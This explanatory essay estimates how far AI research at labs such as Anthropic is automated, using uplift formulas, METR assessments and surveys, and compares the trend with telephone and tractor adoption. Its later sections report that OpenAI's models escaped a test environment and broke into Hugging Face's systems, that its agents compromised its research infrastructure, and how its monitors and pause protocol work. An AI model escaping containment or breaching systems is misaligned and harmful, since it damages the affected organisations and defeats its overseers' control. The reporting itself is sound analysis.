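Under Amdahl's law, if AI instantly does a fraction *f* of the work, uplift *U* is 1/(1 − *f*). Rearranging gives

*f* = 1 − 1/*U*.

An uplift of 2 implies that AI does 50% of the work, 2.8 implies about 65%, and 10 implies 90%. Claude led 26% of the research work at Anthropic in August 2026, which would by itself give an uplift of only 1.35. The true uplift was probably higher, because Claude also helped with most of the other work.

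The conversion is rough because there is more than one kind of uplift. The formula describes parallel uplift, which is like adding more people. When AI takes over half the tasks, the people who used to do them can move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. Several estimates instead describe serial uplift, where the same people do everything faster. Redwood Research considers a parallel uplift much less useful than a serial uplift of the same size. A team of twenty has to coordinate more than a team of ten, and some jobs can't be split.

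If making everyone twice as fast is worth as much as tripling the staff, a serial uplift of 2 implies that AI does 67% of the work, not the 50% the formula gives. The formula therefore tends to underestimate AI's share when the uplift is serial.

The formula also leaves out the time people spend instructing AI and checking its work. Suppose AI does 75% of the tasks, but checking the results takes people a tenth of the time the whole job used to take. Output then rises 2.9-fold instead of fourfold, and the formula gives a share of 65%, not 75%.

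### Eight times as much code

In July 2026 Kwa estimated researcher uplift from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before 2025. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also plan, read, discuss and write. Kwa started with a Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*).

Here *β* is the fraction of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people thought reasonable when asked. If the amount of other work stays the same, uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83. The result depends heavily on *β*, and would be 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding and 4.3 if they had spent 70%.

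More surprisingly, it hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. Kwa tested this with a more general function that includes an elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is low, more code is of little use without more of the other work, and vice versa. When *σ* is high, the two are nearly interchangeable. The Cobb-Douglas function is the case where *σ* is 1.

| *σ* | Coding speedup per hour needed for eight times as much code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
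|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is of little use without other work, researchers will spend less time coding as it gets faster. For total code to rise eightfold anyway, coding must have become extremely fast, which frees up a lot of time for everything else. If code substitutes well for other work, researchers will spend more time on it, and a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the same amount of code. The two effects almost cancel out. When *σ* is close to 1, a small change in it moves the logarithm of uplift in proportion to

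(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*,

where *M* is the factor by which code output has grown. This expression is zero when *M* is e², or about 7.4, so it is lucky that Anthropic's figure was 8.

Kwa's result also shows a problem with converting 2.83 into a share of 65%. Kwa assumes that AI helps only with coding, which used to take half of researchers' time, so AI can't have taken over more than 50% of the original work. The rest of the uplift comes from using more code in each project. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from METR's interviews at Anthropic, where one researcher said that staff used to pass over some ideas that needed a day or two of coding, but now test far more of them with AI. These extra tests make research more productive without replacing any work people used to do.

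Amdahl's law rules out such gains because it assumes a fixed mix of work. Under that assumption, total code could at most have doubled, since the other half of each project would take as long as before.

The largest doubts about Kwa's estimate concern how many lines AI uses and how important the code is. AI may write more lines than a person would to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, software developers who could use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If the ratio is 1.83, a middle value, Anthropic's useful code has grown only 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up important code less than unimportant code, uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1.

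Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more of the rise than that. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, although the newer models did not seem much wordier.

Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build a tool to show how all of a project's tasks depend on one another, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Researchers may also spend more time on code because producing it has become fun. But AI helps with other work too, and if it made that work just 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2.

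Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, which converts to 60% automation. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

### More code but few more releases

A study of ordinary software developers is a reason to take seriously the objection about barely useful code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work on their own.

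The gains shrank at each step toward a finished product. MIT Sloan reports that the extra coding led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports that lines of code rose 741%, pull requests (proposed changes) 65% and releases only 20%. The first figure means 8.4 times as much code, almost the same multiple as at Anthropic. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces but no increase in overall app use.

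Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks later in the process. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is low, at 0.25. If *σ* were that low in Kwa's model, Anthropic's eightfold rise in code would require coding to be about 270 times as fast, with researchers spending under 2% of their time on it, and nobody describes Anthropic that way. *σ* need not match their estimate, because it measures substitution between code and other work rather than between AI and people. But a low *σ* would still be plausible if much of Anthropic's new code were worth less than the old code.

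A rise of 20% to 30% in releases converts to a share of 17% to 23%, far below the 65% from Kwa's basic formula. Releases probably understate the benefit to a research lab, because a lab can learn from code that it runs once and throws away, and because developers may put more into each release than they used to. Lines of code probably overstate the benefit, so Anthropic's uplift from coding is likely between what the two measures suggest.

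### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR avoided the problem of valuing code by examining how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from mid-August to the end of October 2026. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to test the models.

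The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. After October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how difficulty varies among tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fit the data about equally well.

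The estimate also depends on which models are included. Adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz, and made it harder to explain the acceleration as a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived. Including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its progress since, or that other companies may tune their models more to benchmarks, which would make them a misleading comparison. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, so its return to a normal pace could look like an acceleration.

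From all the evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the staff had no consensus. METR also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw signs that it might soon.

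Readers can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic efficiency, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

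Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2. The threshold is crossed if overall progress is twice as fast as the company's best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, its central estimate was just below 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, which is indistinguishable from 2 given the uncertainty in the measurements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

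### Are Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive?

METR's estimate is for overall progress rather than researcher labor, so it can't go directly into the formula for the automation share. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers must be to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

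The first step is to separate progress in software from progress in chips. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so the second step separates labor from experiments. If the two have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, labor uplift is the square of the speedup in algorithms, which gives 4 to 9.

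The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A lab that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so it needs more and more labor to maintain its pace. Anthropic had already been moving faster for months, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, while stressing that it could be substantially higher or lower. This is a serial uplift, equivalent to each researcher working about ten times as fast.

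An uplift of 10 converts to a share of at least 90%, but each step in the calculation magnifies errors from the previous one. The table below starts from different estimates of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, and always credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. It uses Redwood Research's assumptions that algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress and that the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to labor uplift to the power of 0.55. Unlike Cotra's final figure, the results don't allow for ideas getting harder to find.

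| Speed of progress compared with before | Part due to AI | Researcher uplift | Implied automation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.7 | 43% |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.32 times | 2.0 | 51% |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 4.2 | 76% |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 9.3 | 89% |

The exponent of 0.55 is also uncertain, and Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With progress at twice the old rate, an exponent of 0.7 gives an uplift of 3.1 and a share of 68%, while 0.3 gives an uplift of 14 and a share of 93%. Experiment compute could also have grown faster than before, which would reduce the uplift needed to explain the faster progress.

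Benchmark scores could also mislead, because if Anthropic has become better specifically at training models for well-specified tasks, its scores could rise twice as fast without the rest of its research doubling in speed.

An uplift of 10 is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's automation index. In August, Claude led 26% of the work. Even if that work took people no time, they would have had to do the other 74% in about a seventh of the time it used to take. Most of that 74% was at the "collaborates" level, where people still make the decisions. Claude may have led much more by October, but coding alone could not explain the gain. In Kwa's basic formula, an uplift of 10 from coding would require 100 times as much code as before AI.

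Cotra notes that 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls in October. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This would be good supporting evidence if people could judge their own speedup accurately.

### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

The best-known evidence that developers can't reliably judge how much AI speeds them up comes from METR's trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

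The trial's measurement of AI's effect is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. Even at the time, the trial was too small to settle the question. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if effects varied as much as they do between medical and economic trials, repeated trials could have found anything from AI cutting task time by 55% to nearly tripling it. The more lasting result is the gap of about 40 percentage points between the effect developers perceived and the effect the trial measured.

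METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because the developers who benefited most from AI were the least willing to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

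These experiments have therefore become harder to run as AI has improved, and researchers rely more on surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but median answers to questions about how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times.

The two answers differ partly because people use AI for things that would not otherwise be worth doing. If AI builds a researcher an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, the speedup is large, but the project may hardly benefit. A speedup of 3 converts to an automation share of 67%, whereas a gain in value of 1.4 to 2 converts to 29% to 50%. The lower figures are better suited to a substitution model, though they still include valuable extra work that replaces nobody.

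The answers about value may also be too high. METR examined seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts could easily be overrepresented.

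Surveys can also make AI look less capable than it is. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most skeptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%.

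The survey's opening lines told employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule out a dangerous level of capability. Five people at first gave a higher chance, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, but it did not contact people who had given the reassuring answer. According to METR, one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that as a no. METR agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind, but mostly because of other evidence, such as its own tests.

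The October polls at Anthropic have different weaknesses. Employees voted with emoji reactions and could take the question to be about the tasks they now do, many of which they would never have attempted by hand. METR treats the average of 12 as very loose evidence, so the polls add little support to Cotra's estimate, even though the numbers are close.

### Comparing the slopes

Most estimates for Anthropic imply a larger automation share than the 26% that Claude led in August. These figures can both be right, because uplift also reflects Claude's help on tasks it didn't lead. In the earlier invented example of tasks crossing a threshold, Claude led 26% of tasks when its average contribution was 70%. Kwa's central estimate implies a share of 60%, and METR's implies 76%. Both would be consistent with that example, but so would many other combinations.

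Rates of change are more useful for a forecaster to compare than levels, because the rate determines the takeover time. The rate may also be less sensitive to exaggeration. The logit of the implied share equals ln(*U* − 1), so if people always overstate *U* − 1 by the same factor, this raises the logit by a constant without changing its slope.

| Measure | Period | Uplift | Implied share | Rise in logit per year |
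|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of work, METR's survey | March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.3 to 2 | 23% to 50% | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's code, using Kwa's basic formula | Late 2025 to spring 2026 | 1.6 to 2.8 | 37% to 65% | 2.3 |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates | March to October 2026 | 4 to 12 | 75% to 92% | 2.2 |
| Research work that Claude leads | February to August 2026 | not measured | 1% to 26% | 7.1 |

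Each slope has problems. Respondents to METR's survey estimated the 2025 figure from memory, and Anthropic's March survey and October polls may not have used the same question. If AI's code became wordier or less useful over the period, the slope for code is too high. Most of the rise in code also came in a single quarter, when Claude Mythos Preview arrived. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the logit rose at a rate of only about 1.0 a year.

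Even so, the three measures of uplift all rise at most a third as fast as the index. Their rates are much closer to the 0.6 to 1.7 a year in Kwa's timeline model. This supports the suspicion that much of the index's steepness comes from counting a task only when Claude leads it.

The difference matters most near the end of the substitution. If the share implied by Anthropic's code kept rising at 2.3 a year on the logit scale, it would reach 90% in late January 2027, at about the same time as the curve through the two index readings. But it would not reach 99% until February 2028, eight months after the index curve.

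## Does AI research resemble the cases in which the curve worked?

The best-known tests of logistic forecasts involve products competing for buyers, such as fuels, steels and detergents. AI in a lab takes over employees' work, so earlier machines that replaced workers may be a better comparison.

### Telephone operators

In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine that could connect telephone calls. Until then, operators had connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, opened its first dial service in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) investigates why this took almost 90 years.

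AT&T had good reasons to automate call switching quickly. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up over half of its workforce. Connecting calls by hand also became harder as cities grew, because 45,000 subscribers can form more than a billion pairs. The company had plenty of capital and made its own equipment, and its engineers expected machines to reduce the number of operators it needed by 70% to 80%.

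But almost everything else at AT&T depended on the operators. They timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing, and helped callers who didn't know a number. Callers asked for exchanges by name, so AT&T had to add letters to the dial. Each local changeover required new telephones, directories and maintenance staff, and sometimes a new building. Customers had to learn to dial, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.

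Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can block automation. Suppose that billing a call involves two tasks, switching and bookkeeping, and costs $100 before any savings. Automating each task saves $10, and doing both the same way, by hand or by machine, saves $15 because they fit together. The cost is then $85 with both tasks done by hand, $90 with only switching automated, and $65 with both automated. Automating one task raises costs, even though automating both would lower them. A company in this position may automate neither task for years and then automate both at once.

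Once AT&T had worked out how to make the change, the size of each local market determined when it was worth making. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the smaller ones. Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, took 64 and 79 years to go from their first automatic exchange to their last manual one.

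A logistic curve fits the later part of this history well. Dial telephones made up 32% of AT&T's network in 1930 and 60% in 1940, which gives a takeover time of about 38 years. The curve reaches 99% in 1976, two years before the Catalina changeover. But a forecaster in 1930 would have greatly overestimated the pace. If 1% of telephones had dial service in 1920, a curve through that figure and the 1930 one predicts 96% for 1940. The Depression explains some of the shortfall, but AT&T had also converted the easiest and most profitable cities first.

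The share of telephones with dial service also overstates how much labor the machines replaced. In smaller cities, which usually switched all at once, dial service cut the number of operators by more than a third. More than half of the operators stayed, because callers still needed help with long-distance calls, information and emergencies. Telephone companies also hired more clerks, mechanics and managers.

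### Tractors and horses

Tractors replaced horses and mules faster. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimates what share of the pulling power on American farms came from each. The forecasts in the table come from a logistic curve through the 1920 and 1930 shares.

| Year | Tractors' share of power | Logistic forecast | Farms with a tractor | Animal power (1920 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
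| 1920 | 11% | | 4% | 100 |
| 1930 | 40% | | 14% | 78 |
| 1940 | 65% | 79% | 23% | 65 |
| 1950 | 88% | 95% | 47% | 37 |
| 1960 | 97% | 99% | 72% (1959) | 14 |

The forecast was 14 percentage points too high for 1940 but got the general trend right. The other columns show that the extent of the takeover depends on how it is measured. In 1940 tractors supplied 65% of the power, but fewer than a quarter of farms had one, and animal power had fallen by only 35% since 1920. Farmers were using far more power in total, so tractors did much of their work in addition to what animals had done, not in place of it.

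The curve fit the spread of tractors well even though their advantage over horses kept changing. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that tractors spread slowly because they were still improving and because horses, which needed more labor, became unprofitable only when wages rose. They estimate that the quality of the average new tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages halved in the early 1930s and doubled in the 1940s. If wages had stayed at their 1910 level, their model predicts about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s. The slope of the curve therefore depended on prices, including wages, and on engineering.

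Horses also became cheaper as tractors spread. By 1925 a grown horse cost less than half as much as in 1915, after adjusting for inflation, and farmers who already owned horses often kept them. But breeders responded quickly, and the number of foals fell sharply in the early 1920s. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that the shift to tractors was much faster than it appears from the number of surviving horses. In an AI lab, the equivalent early sign might be less hiring for work that AI can do, well before the lab cuts existing staff.

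### From freelancers to AI

There is also some direct evidence of companies replacing workers with AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, an expense-management company, to track firms that were paying online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, and the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

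If we treat AI and freelancers as the only two competitors, AI's share of the combined spending rose from 0% to 95% in less than four years. But most of the AI spending can't have replaced freelancers. Stevens estimates that each dollar cut from freelance spending came with only 3 cents of extra AI spending among the firms that relied most on freelancers, and 30 cents among a group that relied on them somewhat less. Even at 30 cents, replacing the lost freelance work would take only about a twentieth of the firms' AI spending.

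AI may not have caused the whole decline in freelance spending, either. Because the study selected firms that were hiring freelancers in early 2022, some would have stopped anyway when their projects ended. The firms that relied most on freelancers had also spent unusually large amounts on them in late 2021. The savings are probably smaller than they look, because the records don't include what firms spent on engineers and servers to use AI.

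Still, freelance work is the kind that AI should replace quickly. A freelance job usually has written instructions and a price, and ends in a finished product, so a client can give it to AI without reorganizing anything else. Fixing a bug is similar when an automatic test can check the fix. Choosing a lab's next experiment is more like running a switchboard, because it affects what many other people do.

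### Does the work stay the same?

A logistic forecast needs a fixed market, and neither the market for tractors on farms nor the market for AI in labs is fixed. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2016) shows that the tractor market grew in stages. Early tractors crushed corn when driven between the rows, so they could not replace horses on corn farms at any price. They spread through the wheat-growing states in the 1920s. After International Harvester introduced a tractor that could handle row crops, adoption grew fastest in the corn states. A forecaster who had based the curve's ceiling on what tractors could do in 1920 would have set it too low.

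AI models likewise gain abilities that open up whole categories of research work, and labs do more of the work as it gets cheaper. OpenAI reports that its researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since it began keeping track in January 2025, though they also had more computing power. Automation also creates new tasks that a fixed task list leaves out, such as investigating alerts about AI agents' behavior.

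### Does AI's advantage stay steady?

The slope of the tractor curve varied from 0.10 to 0.17 per year, depending on the decade. That was steady enough for a rough forecast, partly because tractors improved over decades. AI models improve noticeably within months, so a slope estimated from one generation of models may not apply to the next.

In Robinson's model of technological learning, the course of a substitution depends partly on how low the new technology's cost eventually falls relative to the old one's. Computers became cheaper than human calculators by several powers of ten, which allowed a very long period of rapid substitution. Nobody knows how low the cost of doing a given piece of research with AI will fall.

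AI also differs from tractors in that it can help design its successor. This feedback could change the slope as automation proceeds, as in the timeline models. A curve fitted to the early data can't show how much the slope would change, because AI contributed little to its own development then.

### What sets the ceiling?

Dial telephones could reach 100% of AT&T's network because a machine could eventually connect every local call. In AI research, the maximum share of the work that AI takes over may depend less on what AI can do than on computing power, human approval or law.

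Computing power limits how many agents a lab can run. If the computation for a task costs more than paying a researcher to do it, the lab will probably leave the task to the researcher. These limits would ease as chips improved, so a curve that appeared to be leveling off could start climbing again.

Requiring human approval would limit some measures of automation but not others. OpenAI says people there still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. If a lab or a government required such approval for every project, AI could still lead 100% of the tasks, but the share of projects it completed without human involvement would stay at zero. A forecaster can't estimate the effect of a law from data collected before it existed.

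### Who decides?

National curves look smooth because they average many separate decisions. Feigenbaum and Gross identified 688 American cities that had at least begun to switch to dial telephones by April 1940. Most of these cities switched their whole population at once, so adoption there jumped from 0% to 100%, and only the national total formed an S-curve.

Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, so their individual decisions average out much less. One lab's automation share could rise fairly smoothly while thousands of employees decide for themselves how much to use AI. It could also jump when management lets agents approve code changes, or drop when a security team takes away the agents' access. Forecasting that share may therefore be more like predicting when a particular city will switch than predicting the national curve.

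### Why automation could be faster than in the past

AT&T had to build and install switching equipment in every exchange, and farmers had to buy millions of tractors. But a lab can give a new model to all its researchers on the day it is ready, if it has enough chips to run it. The lab also has no equivalent of the farmers' horses, which could still work when tractors became available.

AI labs also build the tool they are adopting. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that this gives them unusual control over the speed of automation. They know which tasks are holding up their research, can train models on records of what their own researchers do, and can move people and computing power to the problem. The essay predicts that AI research will be automated more steadily than other intellectual work, because labs are always working on it. If so, a fitted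 curve should suit AI research better than it suits most jobs.

AT&T's history is a reason not to rely too much on this argument. AT&T also made its own equipment and knew that switchboards were limiting its growth, but it still took 59 years after its first dial service to finish replacing them. The main difference is that AT&T had to change the habits of millions of customers and get approval from regulators. Most of an AI lab's research happens inside the company, and agents can use the same code, documents and chat channels as the staff, so a lab can hand over many tasks without redesigning the work around them.

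### Why it could be slower

Even so, handing work to agents can force a lab to rebuild the systems around them. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed, including stronger barriers between workloads, tighter limits on internet access, and more monitoring. The company says they were costly and delayed its most advanced research. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads still had to be moved to the new systems.

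Someone also has to take responsibility for what the agents do. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. More agents are likely to produce more alerts, so the human work of checking them could grow with automation unless the monitoring improves.

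AI agents also compete with experiments for computing power, because an agent that replaces a researcher uses chips that could have trained a model. Monitoring takes additional computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what is used to run the monitored models. Tractors, by contrast, freed farmland for other uses by replacing farm horses and mules, which ate the output of about 22% of American cropland around 1900.

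A takeover lasting several decades, as at AT&T, seems unlikely given how quickly Anthropic's automation index rose in 2026. But the last part could be slow. AT&T reached 60% about 20 years after its first dial service and needed another 38 years to finish. Its small rural exchanges were late to convert, and the equivalent in AI research may be decisions that are rare, hard to check and have serious consequences if wrong.

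### OpenAI's pause

A lab can also slow down on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking skills when they escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives this breach as one of two reasons for the pause that followed. The other was evidence on August 7 that Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, might have critical hacking abilities.

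OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It emphasized that it had not paused all research or all training, and had paused no products.

OpenAI later published figures on where the computing power went. On July 20 it temporarily shut down a service used for training, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. By contrast, when restrictions followed the August 7 finding, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week, but the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra's share of the total fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

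The pause therefore slowed work on one model much more than it slowed research as a whole. It also didn't stop staff from using the models they already had, and August was still the record month for experiments per researcher. By delaying better models, a pause in training might slow later growth in the automation share without causing an immediate drop.

A longer pause that did stop the share from rising could badly mislead a forecaster. Suppose AI leads 26% of a lab's work, and the logit of that share normally rises by 0.3 a month. If growth stops for three months and then resumes for three, the share reaches 46%. A forecaster who fits a curve to the 26% and 46% readings without allowing for the pause will estimate a slope of 0.15 a month. They will predict that the share will take about 16 more months to reach 90%, when it will take about 8 if there are no more pauses.

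### Proposals to pace AI development

OpenAI's pause came amid wider calls for AI companies to slow down. On July 28, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the company might need to pace AI development, Forkast reported. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a nonbinding letter urging governments and the industry to pace it together, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

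The effect of a slowdown would depend on who took part. Nick Moës, who runs The Future Society, an AI policy organization, argues that a pause has to cover the whole industry, because a company that stops alone risks losing its place to a competitor. If one lab paused and its rivals did not, AI's share of that lab's research might level off while AI's share across the industry kept rising. OpenAI points out that the rules would also have to cover what labs do with the computing power they free up. Otherwise, a limit on the most capable models could move research to slightly weaker ones.

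Wars and depressions interrupted earlier substitutions too. During the Second World War, copper shortages nearly halted AT&T's installation of dial equipment, but the substitution later resumed. The copper shortage was unrelated to how many telephones already had dials, whereas OpenAI paused because its models had become more capable. OpenAI says it will slow or stop again if it can't make a system safe enough. Such decisions may become more likely the faster AI research is automated, so a forecaster can't treat them as random interruptions around a fixed curve.
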